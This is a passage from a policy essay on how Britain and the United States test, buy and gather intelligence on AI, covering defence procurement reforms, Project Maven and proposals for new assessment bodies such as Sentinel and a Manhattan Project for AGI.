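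Secrecy is a more serious problem. Outside scientists could check CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro because the centre published its method and scores. They could argue about the weight it gave to mathematics, or run the public tests themselves. An intelligence assessment usually stays secret, partly to protect sources, so a mistake can go uncorrected for years, as the American forecast of the first Soviet bomb did. CAISI had stopped publishing before Clayton took over the task force, and an intelligence chief has less reason than most officials to insist that it resume.

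The task force's subject is also largely domestic, since most of the leading AI companies and many of their users are American. American intelligence agencies exist mainly to watch foreigners, and the law limits what they may collect about Americans. If Clayton's agencies gather information about how the companies work, they may come close to that limit. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, had already criticised Trump's June memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

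Ferguson's presence is a partial answer, because the FTC can investigate American companies openly under consumer law. Trump also said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. The arrangement could work well if Ferguson handles the companies while Clayton deals with foreign intelligence, but the published descriptions of the task force do not divide the work that way.

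The task force's shortage of technical staff is the objection Clayton could most easily address. The members named so far are mostly politicians, lawyers and senior officials, and they have sent the scientific questions to an outside council. CAISI has the test results and experience working with companies, but it has a small budget and, in early November, had no permanent director. The administration could appoint a permanent director and give CAISI a formal role in writing the February report.

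## Defence ministries and AI research in Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI test AI models that companies have built, while defence ministries have to decide which AI research to pay for and which results the armed forces should use. In the 1940s Vannevar Bush's research office could hire many of the best American scientists and choose the problems they worked on. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now do the leading AI research, fund it themselves and have mostly civilian customers. Ministries therefore buy, test and adapt AI more than they direct research into it.

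Britain's Ministry of Defence spent £3.1 billion on all research and development in 2024/25, according to Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*. The largest technology companies each invest tens of billions of dollars a year in data centres alone. The ministry also has less influence over these companies than over arms manufacturers. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told MPs that an arms manufacturer depends on the ministry as its main customer, but an AI company may have many others (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, 2025).

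### Who decides in Britain

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the ministry's research body. It dates from 2001, when the government split its defence research agency in two. The larger part became a company, QinetiQ, which the government later sold. Dstl kept the work that ministers thought a private company should not do, including chemical and biological defence at Porton Down.

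Dstl employs its own scientists and pays outsiders for research. In one year it spent £413 million with companies based in Britain on 1,128 pieces of new technology, according to the UK government's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025 two pager* (2025). The total covers all its subjects, not only AI.

The government created UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) in July 2025 to get promising technology ready for the armed forces. It has a protected budget of £400 million a year. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) lists four earlier innovation bodies that UKDI absorbed, including the Defence and Security Accelerator, which gave grants to small companies.

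Dstl and UKDI both belong to the National Armaments Director Group, which buys the forces' equipment. Its head, Rupert Pearce, used to run a space company. In June 2026 he told peers that the group has 27,000 people from 14 organisations, which had 70 boards between them (House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, *SDR implementation*, 2026).

The third body, the Defence AI Centre, is a partnership between Dstl, the ministry's digital branch and its main equipment-buying organisation. It advises the rest of the ministry on AI, writes technical guidance and deals with companies and universities.

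Suppose a Dstl team finds a better way to recognise vehicles in drone video. UKDI can pay a company to turn the method into a working product, after agreeing priorities with the Military Strategic Headquarters. The Defence AI Centre can advise on how to test it. But the army still has to want the product, find money to buy it in quantity and train soldiers to use it.

*UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, finds more than £5 billion for military AI in the government's four-year Defence Investment Plan. UKDI will receive £1.6 billion over about the same period, and AI is only one of its subjects, so most of the money for military AI must come through other parts of the ministry. The trade association techUK says in *DefTech and the DIP* that it understands about £200 million of UKDI's annual budget is already committed.

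This makes it uncertain how much UKDI can centralise. When UKDI opened, the defence think tank RUSI pointed out in *Same, Same but Different?* that the government's description of it as an "umbrella" was open to interpretation. The government expected UKDI to be fully operational by July 2026. In June Pearce said the group that houses it was still settling in.

### What the Defence Committee found

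In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee, relying mostly on evidence from early 2024, reported a "say-do gap" at the Ministry of Defence. The committee found that the ministry wrote of AI transforming war but still treated it as a novelty. The ministry was good at small experiments and prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment that the forces used widely.

The ministry's 2022 AI strategy said that AI had no single owner. One unit set policy, the Defence AI Centre handled technical questions, and the army, navy and air force had their own AI centres. Companies did not know whether the Defence AI Centre could tell the services what to do. A one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, ran the centre, and some witnesses were unsure whether it had an office.

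The MPs wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, to take the lead, as Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, had suggested. He thought a senior official responsible only for AI would produce a lot of conferences and abstract talk. His concern has some merit, because a commander wants to find submarines or shoot down drones, and AI is only one way to do it. But the Chief of the Defence Staff has many other duties, so in practice somebody more junior would still have to settle most disputes.

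The committee also found a shortage of people who understood AI. It recommended more teaching about AI in military education and easier movement between civilian and defence jobs. Outside specialists had trouble getting security clearance. AI experts also had little influence on what the ministry bought, a committee finding that Di Cooke highlights in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

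Several witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to the armed forces, including Palantir and Anduril, so they had an interest in telling MPs that the ministry should buy more and faster. But other evidence supported them. The ministry had promised cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022 and missed that deadline. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister at the time of the hearings, agreed that the ministry was not yet fully prepared for AI.

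The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Four days later Lord Coaker, a defence minister, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) that the ministry had more than 400 AI projects and programmes and that the Defence AI Centre brought its efforts together. The committee, however, had complained that so few projects got past the trial stage, rather than about the number of projects.

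The committee had asked for a fund to scale up successful prototypes, and UKDI partly meets that request. The Defence Investment Plan repeats a promise to spend 10 per cent of the equipment budget on new technology. This promise could help more than UKDI's budget, because it applies to the money that buys equipment in quantity.

### The three-month route

The ministry's normal buying process has six stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. It suits a warship, whose designers have to settle most of the details before construction starts. Software companies usually release a basic version and keep improving it as they see how people use it. Stringer told MPs that a new drone in Ukraine worked for only a few weeks before the other side learned to defeat it, so a force that took years to agree a specification could not keep up.

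On 1 April 2026 the ministry divided its purchases into three groups, each with its own target for signing a contract. Army Technology gives the targets:

| What the ministry is buying | Target |
|---|---|
| Major platforms, such as ships, tanks and aircraft | 2 years |
| Upgrades, such as sensors, communications and weapons | 1 year |
| Software, AI and off-the-shelf drones | 3 months |

Cooke compares the three-month target with an earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million. This makes the reform look more dramatic than it is, because the old average included ships and aircraft, which still have a two-year target. According to UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Luke Pollard put the previous average for major platforms at six years. A fair test would compare AI contracts before and after April 2026.

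Jim Carter, who runs the commercial side of Pearce's group, gave early figures when he appeared beside Pearce to give evidence in June. Simple purchases were taking about 60 days on average to reach a contract. A small team called Commercial X had signed about 940 contracts, which took an average of 54 days each, falling to 44 days in 2026. Two-thirds of those contracts went to small and medium-sized companies.

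Commercial X had been working for a year or two before the new targets began. Pearce said its founders had told it, in effect, "Rules don't apply. See what happens", and let it sign contracts worth up to £50 million. It was already agreeing contracts faster than the three-month target, so its record shows that quick contracts are possible but not that the April reform made them quicker.

The 60-day average may also understate how long purchases take. Carter spoke 77 days after the reform began. If he counted only purchases that started under the new rules, the average could not include any that took longer than 77 days, because they had not yet finished. The average will be more reliable after a year or two.

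The target also covers only the time until a contract is signed, whereas the Defence Committee was worried about what happens afterwards. A company could win a contract in three months and deliver a prototype that no regiment ever uses. Carter did have one example of equipment reaching users quickly, an anti-drone system called Skyhammer that the ministry bought in April 2026 and put into service within four weeks. But Pearce admitted that he didn't yet have satisfactory measures of his group's performance.

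Pearce's best evidence that the ministry can speed up is its buying for Ukraine. The same staff bought equipment for both countries, sometimes on consecutive days, and worked much faster for Ukraine. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, who had led much of that work, blamed spending controls and procedure for the slower British purchases. She also said that a country at war worries much less about whether its equipment is safe for its own soldiers. Britain should be able to copy the quicker paperwork, but it has good reason to keep the safety checks.

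### Who decides in the United States

As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael is the Defense Department's chief technology officer and now oversees much of its AI research and adoption. DARPA, the research agency created after Sputnik, reports to him and has a budget of about $4 billion a year for all its subjects.

In August 2025 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, also gave Michael control of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The department had created this office in 2022 from several smaller ones to get data and AI into everyday use, and it had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

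Under this arrangement DARPA looks for new methods, and the AI office helps the armed forces use methods that already work, many of them commercial. In July 2025 the AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies had already developed their models for civilian customers, so DARPA didn't need to.

Because Michael oversees both DARPA and the AI office, he can pass a promising result from one to the other without negotiating with another part of the Pentagon. But he may favour quick results over DARPA's slower work. The AI office also no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary, who has more authority over the armed services than Michael does. The services still have their own laboratories and most of the money for buying equipment, so DARPA depends on them to adopt its results, as it did in 1958.

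Congress sets some of the rules through an annual defence authorisation act. The act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, chair the committee. It must study what rival countries are doing and how AI might develop, including systems that could match people at most mental work. It must also advise on how the department should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

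The same act required a team to work out a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses. This task is closer to ordinary buying decisions than the steering committee's long-range study is.

The steering committee's chairs are senior enough to move money and settle arguments between the services, which the head of Britain's Defence AI Centre could not do. But they will have little time to examine evidence themselves, so the report's quality will depend heavily on their staff. Jay Clayton's task force has to report about two weeks later on an overlapping subject. If the two groups don't share their evidence, the president and Congress could receive different accounts of the same danger.

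### Project Maven, from trial to use

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April that year the Defense Department started Project Maven to have software pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Its first-year budget was reportedly about $70 million. Companies and universities had already developed the basic technique, in which people label objects in thousands of pictures and the software learns to recognise similar ones. The department supplied the military pictures and paid companies to adapt the technique.

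Analysts began using the first version of Maven in December 2017, eight months after the project started, on video from the war against Islamic State. The wartime radar jammer Carpet took 22 months, but Terman's engineers had to invent much of what they needed.

Google was one of the first companies to work on Maven. Thousands of its employees objected to helping with drone warfare, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract. The department continued the project with other companies, especially Palantir. Over the next few years Maven grew from a tool for analysing video into a system that combines many kinds of information on one screen and helps officers choose targets.

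In May 2024 the army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system, worth up to $480 million. A year later the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Neither figure includes the pay of the military staff involved or the cost of the drones and satellites that supply the information.

Maven got past the stage where the British committee found most projects stop. It helped that the project started with a problem officers already had, and that senior officials protected its budget. But the department went from depending partly on Google, which left, to depending heavily on Palantir. A company's software becomes harder to replace as more units learn to use it.

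### Buying something that keeps changing

An AI system that works on delivery may fail six months later even if nobody changes it, whereas a tank will probably still work if soldiers maintain it. For example, software trained to recognise armoured vehicles from pictures taken in summer may miss them in snow, or after the enemy covers them with a new kind of netting. Engineers then have to collect new pictures, retrain the model and test it again.

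The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, requires staff to keep checking a system throughout its life. Cooke's main criticism is that the ministry's contracts do not yet reflect these rules. Standard defence contracts cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its price, the ministry may own the computers but have no right to the model running on them.

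Cooke wants contracts to specify who will pay for monitoring, what drop in performance will trigger retraining and who will decide. Each supplier would also leave a copy of the model and its data with a neutral third party, which could release them to the ministry if the supplier failed. Small updates would get a short test and major ones a full test. Otherwise the ministry would either repeat months of checks after every update or accept changes that nobody had examined.

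These suggestions are practical, though the third-party copy would probably be the hardest to get. A small company working only for the ministry might agree to provide one, but a company with a leading general-purpose model has little reason to hand over its most valuable property for one customer. The ministry would also need expensive computers and skilled staff to run the copy.

Upkeep may be harder to fund than the original purchase. Pearce told peers that day-to-day spending used to make up about 80 per cent of the defence budget and was heading for 50 per cent, with the rest going on investment. He worried that the ministry would have funds for equipment but too few people to manage it. AI makes this worse if monitoring and retraining the systems must be funded from the same budget as wages and fuel.

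The British army is already buying AI on a large scale through a £900 million framework, an agreement that lets the ministry order from 26 suppliers without a new competition open to everyone. The suppliers are to provide AI that helps commanders make decisions in a programme called ASGARD. Half of them are small or medium-sized British companies. Having many suppliers gives the army alternatives only if it can move its data between them and tell which product is better.

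### A stronger government laboratory or more reliance on suppliers

The ministry needs its own experts to judge what companies offer, because suppliers can choose examples on which their software works well. It has started a testing facility called the AI Model Arena, which tries models on realistic military tasks, with varied data and deliberate attempts to fool them. Cooke wants to make the facility permanent, with Dstl providing secure places to test. This would let the ministry check suppliers' claims about military products, as CAISI checked DeepSeek's claims with private tests.

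A government laboratory can also do research that has no civilian market or must stay secret, such as recognising a submarine from its noise, and can work on ideas that may take ten years. techUK, which represents companies that might receive such funding, found no money in the Defence Investment Plan for long-term research of the kind DARPA supports. A laboratory or agency with only one-year targets would have trouble funding such work.

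The main argument for relying on suppliers is that companies can pay AI researchers far more than the civil service can and have computers that no defence laboratory could match. A general-purpose model built by Dstl would probably be worse than those soldiers could use on their phones. In January 2025 the defence minister Maria Eagle said that the ministry had to draw on outside expertise because so much AI has both civilian and military uses, according to UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI*.

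A laboratory that builds its own products can also become a poor judge of other people's. Jones suspected that this had happened at Porton over German nerve gas. Dstl could make the same mistake if it had to choose between its own software and a company's.

Dependence on suppliers is more dangerous when they are foreign. American export controls cut AISI off from some models in June 2026, and a similar order could affect a system British forces were using in a war. The government is trying to build up British suppliers, and on 2 December 2026 it announced the first two winners of a scheme to support them in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). A British company may still build its product on an American model, so Cooke wants suppliers to disclose whose models they use and which country the computers are in.

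Open-weight models are a partial solution. Dstl could download one, train it on secret data and keep it running whatever its developer or a foreign government decided. The model would be somewhat less capable, and because several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, Dstl would also need to check for hidden weaknesses.

The ministry would get most value from a stronger Dstl if the new staff tested, adapted and took apart AI systems, and left building the largest general-purpose models to companies. Those skills would also help scientific intelligence. In 1944 Farnborough could reconstruct the V-2 that crashed in Sweden because the government employed engineers who knew how. A drone captured today may carry AI software, and a company that sells a competing product has a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

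## Proposals for new bodies to assess and respond to AI

Britain and the United States now have bodies that test AI models and others that buy them for the armed forces. Between 2023 and 2026, former officials, think tanks and legislators argued that this was not enough and proposed new organisations to watch foreign laboratories, compare countries' strength in AI, bargain for access to American models, or build human-level AI before China does. Governments have adopted parts of several plans, usually without the powers and money that the proposers thought essential.

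### Cummings and the laboratory stage

In 2024 Dominic Cummings published long notes on R. V. Jones's memoir and added his own lessons for government. Cummings asks who is responsible for detecting Chinese advances in AI while they are still in the laboratory. He says he put the question to officials in 2020, when he worked for Boris Johnson, and that "the answers were dreadful."

The question comes from Jones's late start. Cummings argues that if a few able scientists had begun work well before the war, civilians could have looked at German bases while travel was still easy, and Jones would have had files and contacts ready. Instead, Britain had to detect German weapons that were already in development or production. AI presents the same problem. CAISI could test DeepSeek's V4 Pro only after the company released it. A report from inside a laboratory might have given months of notice.

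Cummings wants a small team of the best people available, with one person responsible for the results and as few layers of management as possible above the team. He thinks whoever understands the subject best should be in the room with the prime minister. He also thinks any reorganisation that keeps the same officials will fail, so his plan depends on replacing the way the civil service recruits. He doesn't design the body in detail or suggest a budget.

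The history supports him on timing, because nobody in British intelligence could answer when the Tizard Committee asked about German radar in 1939. It supports him less firmly on access, because Jones's own route to Churchill depended on Lindemann.

His case against committees is much weaker, and the lesson may be more about who sits on them than whether to have them. The Tizard and MAUD committees, which were right about radar and the atomic bomb, consisted mainly of scientists who knew the subject. The joint committee that drove Jones out had hardly anyone with experience of scientific intelligence.

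Cummings also calls the British system "totally impervious to failure" since Jones left, but by 1964 the government had undone most of the post-war division of scientific intelligence. He credits the wartime successes to rare individuals who protected themselves from normal Whitehall. David Edgerton's *Warfare State*, a history of Britain from 1920 to 1970, makes that explanation harder to accept because it rejects the common picture of a feeble interwar government that failed to arm.

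Cummings wants a mixture of institutions, so that someone who disagrees with the accepted view can reach senior people without being silenced by a boss. This is probably his best lesson, though it is one of the less quoted. It fits the rocket dispute, in which Sandys could take the case to ministers despite Lindemann's doubts, but is harder to reconcile with putting one exceptional person in charge.

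A reader commented that the most capable people they knew earned far more in private industry and had very narrow specialisms, so would neither want such a job nor be especially good at it. The reader added that a team free from bureaucratic interference would also face few checks on how it spent public money. Cummings's notes suggest an answer on recruitment, since he thinks such people have gone to start-ups where they can build things without personnel departments in the way. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than companies, which suggests that interesting work and some freedom help. The notes offer no comparable answer to the misuse of money.

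Britain has not publicly given anyone the job Cummings asked about, although the intelligence agencies may be doing it in secret. The United States went further in June 2026, when Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI.

### Blair and Hague's taskforce and laboratory

In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, complained that the government's advisers had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT was headline news. The government's AI strategy barely mentioned language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Most of the people who understood the latest AI worked for companies, so Blair and Hague thought consulting more senior professors would not solve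 the problem.

They wanted the new Foundation Model Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, choose its own staff and invest without the Treasury's usual approval. They also proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, which would test the most capable models and look for ways to control them. Sentinel would advise Britain and its allies on how close very advanced AI was, and might help coordinate a slowdown. Companies could give it their code voluntarily at first, and international law might later require them to.

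Blair and Hague compared an AI taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce more carefully than most. The Vaccine Taskforce was set up to obtain vaccines, and it could do most of its work with companies outside government. An AI taskforce would have to find out which problems it could usefully solve, and it would need the cooperation of many departments. Blair and Hague therefore suggested an exploratory phase, after which the prime minister would approve a small number of missions.

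Rishi Sunak's government did much of this, and the taskforce soon focused on testing models and became AISI. But AISI has no legal right to companies' code, and it has far less money than Blair and Hague thought necessary. They compared Sentinel with Google DeepMind, which had been spending about £1 billion a year, and said funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally. AISI's influence suggests they overestimated the funding needed, probably because testing a model costs much less than building one.

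A body that can avoid the Treasury's checks may waste money without anyone noticing. Blair and Hague answered this objection by saying that a normal business case requires researchers to say in advance what they will discover. That is a good reason to relax the approval process, but not to exempt the taskforce from a later audit.

To help government compete with company pay, Blair and Hague proposed a "tour of duty" in which industry experts would spend a year in government. Someone who expects to return to OpenAI in twelve months may be reluctant to criticise it. Blair and Hague wanted a code of conduct to limit this risk but insisted that it should involve little paperwork. To reduce duplication, they also proposed dissolving the government's AI Council and winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

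### A taskforce to bargain for access

Three years later, American export controls on Anthropic's models prompted a different British proposal. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence argue that Britain can no longer assume it will have access to the best AI. The controls restricted British access for three weeks, and while they lasted Anthropic withdrew the affected model from everyone, including Americans. Lawrence is a former Treasury adviser. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published the article as the authors' own view.

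They want Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce to spend this parliament building enough leverage to guarantee long-term access. It would have a protected budget, quick ministerial approval and permission to make bets that might fail. It would also have the power to direct other departments, especially those responsible for energy and housing, to remove obstacles to new data centres.

Data centres are central to the plan because American companies are short of sites and electricity. Britain would offer these companies good terms to build there, and in return they would guarantee Britain access to their models. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. Coleman and Lawrence also want Britain to control enough computing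 power to keep critical services running on open-weight models if it loses access to the American ones.

The weak point is that a contract with an American company does not bind the American government. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and the June controls still cut it off. Coleman and Lawrence answer that companies with expensive buildings in Britain would lobby Washington to restore access. Lobbying might shorten a dispute, but it wouldn't help much during one, so the fallback capacity is the stronger part of their plan.

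The powers of direction raise a harder question about accountability. Patrick Vallance, who chairs the Taskforce, sits in the House of Lords and has no constituents. If the Taskforce told the housing ministry to approve a data centre that local people opposed, a minister would have to defend somebody else's decision. The proposal predicts friction between departments and argues that the centre of government should push decisions through in the national interest. It relies on Vallance to do so tactfully, but his successor would inherit the same powers.

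The government had already created the Taskforce, but with a much wider purpose than securing access. Coleman and Lawrence's mission would be easier to judge, because officials could count megawatts and test whether a hospital system keeps working when they switch it to another model. But they could not fully test a guarantee of access until the US government next tried to withdraw it.

### An office to compare countries' technology

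In the United States, Michael Bennet, Ben Sasse and Mark Warner, senators from both parties, proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis in *The American Technology Leadership Act*. The Defense Department compares American ships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but the senators pointed out that nobody did the same for AI or quantum computing. Bennet and Warner proposed the office again in June 2023, this time with Todd Young.

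Under the *Global Technology Leadership Act*, a 2023 U.S. Senate bill, the president's advisers on science, economics and national security would jointly choose the office's priorities. The office could buy commercial data and request data and reports from any agency, provided secret sources were protected. A federally funded research centre or a university laboratory would support its work. Other agencies would get unclassified versions of its analyses where possible, and Congress would get an annual report on its activities. The bill authorised $20 million for the first year.

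This design addresses several common objections. A research centre can pay more flexibly than the civil service and keep in touch with outside scientists, while the annual report gives Congress some control. The office would also study both sides, which intelligence agencies find difficult.

The office's purpose was less neutral than its methods, because the bill required it to support policies that would "ensure United States leadership". An office with that job has little reason to report that the American lead is safe. Its work would also have overlapped with that of the intelligence agencies and, later, with CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models. The sponsors answered that no existing body was responsible for the whole comparison.

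The bill did not become law. More recent bills would mostly ask existing departments for reports, which is cheaper:

- The *China AI Threat Assessment Act*, which AIP (2025), the American Institute of Physics, summarises, would require a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI. Such estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint assessments.
- The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report on China's advanced AI and its supply chains within 180 days, then annual reports for three years.
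- A House draft that Dang, in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*, describes would have the State Department compare Chinese and American systems side by side and name leading Chinese figures.

Commissioning reports avoids the need for another agency, but the people who write them usually go back to other work afterwards. The staff of a permanent office would remember why last year's estimate was wrong. Congress has so far gone further on biotechnology than on AI. In December 2025 it ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology, along with a "mission manager" for China (U.S. Congress, 2025).

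### An intelligence centre for foreign AI

Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology, told senators that most of the information about rivals' AI was in open sources, but the United States had no way to track how quickly those rivals were advancing. She recommended a national centre to monitor it. Without one, she argued, officials could not tell whether American policy was too slow or too fast.

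CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* gives an idea of what such a centre could do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used Chinese-language sources to identify the people and institutions trying to move from narrow towards general AI, and described work at about 30 organisations. It also proposed tracking them continuously. This comes close to answering Cummings's question about the laboratory stage. During the war, Rudolf Peierls used German journals and lecture lists in much the same way to judge whether Germany had a large atomic programme.

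Open sources are weakest when a laboratory stops publishing. An analyst could notice if a group of Chinese researchers suddenly published nothing, but would need secret intelligence to find out why.

The main designs for a centre differ in where they would put it and what its staff could see.

| Proposal | Place in government | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National S&T Analysis Center | Independent agency outside the intelligence community | Open sources |
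| Techno-Economic Intelligence Center | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | All sources, including secret ones |
| Frontier analysis unit | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Model tests and confidential reports from companies |

CSET proposed the independent agency, whose staff could work with universities and companies much more openly than intelligence officers can. This openness matters because only about a quarter of the world's research spending is American, according to the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022). But the plan would separate open sources from secret ones, and someone else would have to combine them. Jones faced the same problem, because information is collected by source but has to be reported by subject.

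The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, proposed the Techno-Economic Intelligence Center as an economic "nerve center" for policymakers. After DeepSeek's models surprised Washington in early 2025, an article in The Cipher Brief suggested building it from a small emerging-technology office already under the DNI. The centre could analyse every kind of evidence, plan collection and deal with companies. This would bring collection and collation closer together than the other plans, although the CIA and NSA would still run their own operations.

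The newest detailed proposal is *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The paper proposes turning part of CAISI into a frontier analysis unit. Companies would send the unit confidential forecasts, and the unit would help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect. Every quarter, it would send a report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, the DNI, cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders.

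They argue that a small office could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years in advance by extending trends in computing power. This is plausible, since the trends were public. Predicting the progress of a secret foreign programme is harder, as the CIA found with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The institute worries most about recruitment. In 2025 most federal technical staff could earn no more than $195,200, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff. The institute wants to raise CAISI's budget to between $50 million and $100 million a year and let agencies pay a few experts outside the normal scales. It also suggests a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their company jobs. This would ease the pay problem but create a conflict of interest,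 because these specialists might assess their employers' competitors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another way around federal pay rules. The government would set up a federally funded research centre alongside CAISI, with more freedom to recruit and expand.

CAISI's unit would also have a conflict of interest, because the institute wants CAISI both to help American companies win the AI race and to tell the government how the race is going. This would give CAISI a reason to describe China as close behind, since that strengthens the case for helping the companies.

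Other critics think the intelligence agencies need fewer offices. A later article in The Cipher Brief argues that overlapping bureaucracies make agencies work alone, and recommends reshaping existing bodies, including one for open sources. In 2025 a bill in the U.S. Congress would have moved or abolished several intelligence centres. Supporters of a new centre can reply that nobody currently has the job of combining evidence on foreign AI. Their reply is more convincing if the centre replaces an existing body, as it would under the plan to upgrade the DNI's current office.

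Parts of these plans are moving through Congress. Draft legislation from the House Science Committee (2026) would provide for classified and unclassified tests of both American and foreign models. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), a House bill would require the DNI to have a chief AI officer. That official would mainly help the agencies use AI rather than assess China's AI.

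### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most ambitious American proposal goes beyond watching China and comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024, the commission called on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Under the proposal, the government could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. MeriTalk adds that the Pentagon would have a role in giving the project priority.

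According to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission gave no specific plan for the investment. Two months later, SCSP's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) recommended several "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, with teams to plan short- and long-term strategy.

Members of the commission defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). One of them, Kuiken, said the United States should assume that China's progress would surprise it and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to find that China was ahead. This argument has some merit, because American intelligence was badly late in 1949. But if the evidence about China is poor, it is also a weak basis for starting a race. A government in that position would normally seek better evidence as well as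 protect itself against being wrong.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is rising on China's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If that is right, an American crash programme could persuade Beijing to start the race the commission feared. CNAS also doubts that building AGI first would automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to find uses that worked and were worth the cost.

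The original Manhattan Project is a warning here. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but the project continued after the British concluded that Germany was far behind. By then it had its own factories, staff and military purpose.

Supporters of a crash programme can argue that waiting is also dangerous, because the United States might have little time to catch up if China built AGI first. Because of this risk, CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to copy or steal the technology. Its more useful recommendation is a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models. This would cost far less than a race and would help the president decide whether a race was necessary.

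Assessments can also reduce the pressure to race, as satellite photographs did when they showed that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to develop tools that could check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement to slow AI development. Such an agreement would need evidence trusted by both countries, which neither country's intelligence service could supply alone.

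Secrecy is another difficulty. Cummings admires how the Manhattan Project was managed, but he points out that Soviet spies penetrated it so thoroughly that Stalin knew more about some parts of it than Truman did. A secret AGI programme would face similar attempts at spying, and it would lose criticism from outside researchers who might notice a safety problem.

The government would also have to compete with the companies for staff. General Groves could offer physicists the only well-funded programme of its kind in the country. In 2025, by contrast, the American military headquarters for the Middle East bought 28 advanced AI chips for classified work and considered this a large number, while companies were building data centres with tens of thousands of them. The commission recognises this in preferring partnerships with companies, but these would leave much of the expertise and control outside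 the government.

Congress has not created the programme. The Energy Department is building AI data centres with companies, which serves part of the same aim, and the Pentagon's steering committee on future AI is studying human-level systems. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a much smaller "AGI Preparedness Initiative", closer to Jones's scientific intelligence work than to General Groves's Manhattan Project. It would study the consequences of AGI for national security, analyse competition with China and develop countermeasures against rivals' military AI.

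### Whether wartime bodies are good models

Cummings's strongest argument for using wartime examples is that war exposes mistakes quickly, while in peacetime officials can hide a fallacy almost indefinitely. When Jones predicted a beam, an aircraft could look for it that night. But this difference also counts against giving a peacetime body wartime freedom, because a confident small team could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

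Some judgements about AI can be tested much sooner than others. A forecast of a Chinese model's ability can be checked when the company releases the model, perhaps within months, but a judgement that people could lose control of a future system may not be tested until it is too late to correct a mistake. The case for a small team with wide discretion is therefore stronger for tracking foreign models than for deciding how much risk to accept.

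Coleman and Lawrence concede that an AI emergency will not have as obvious a start as the pandemic did. They conclude that the government should grant emergency powers and money early, while its decisions can still affect Britain's position. But it would be hard to know when to withdraw the powers, since nobody can say what would mark the end of the emergency.

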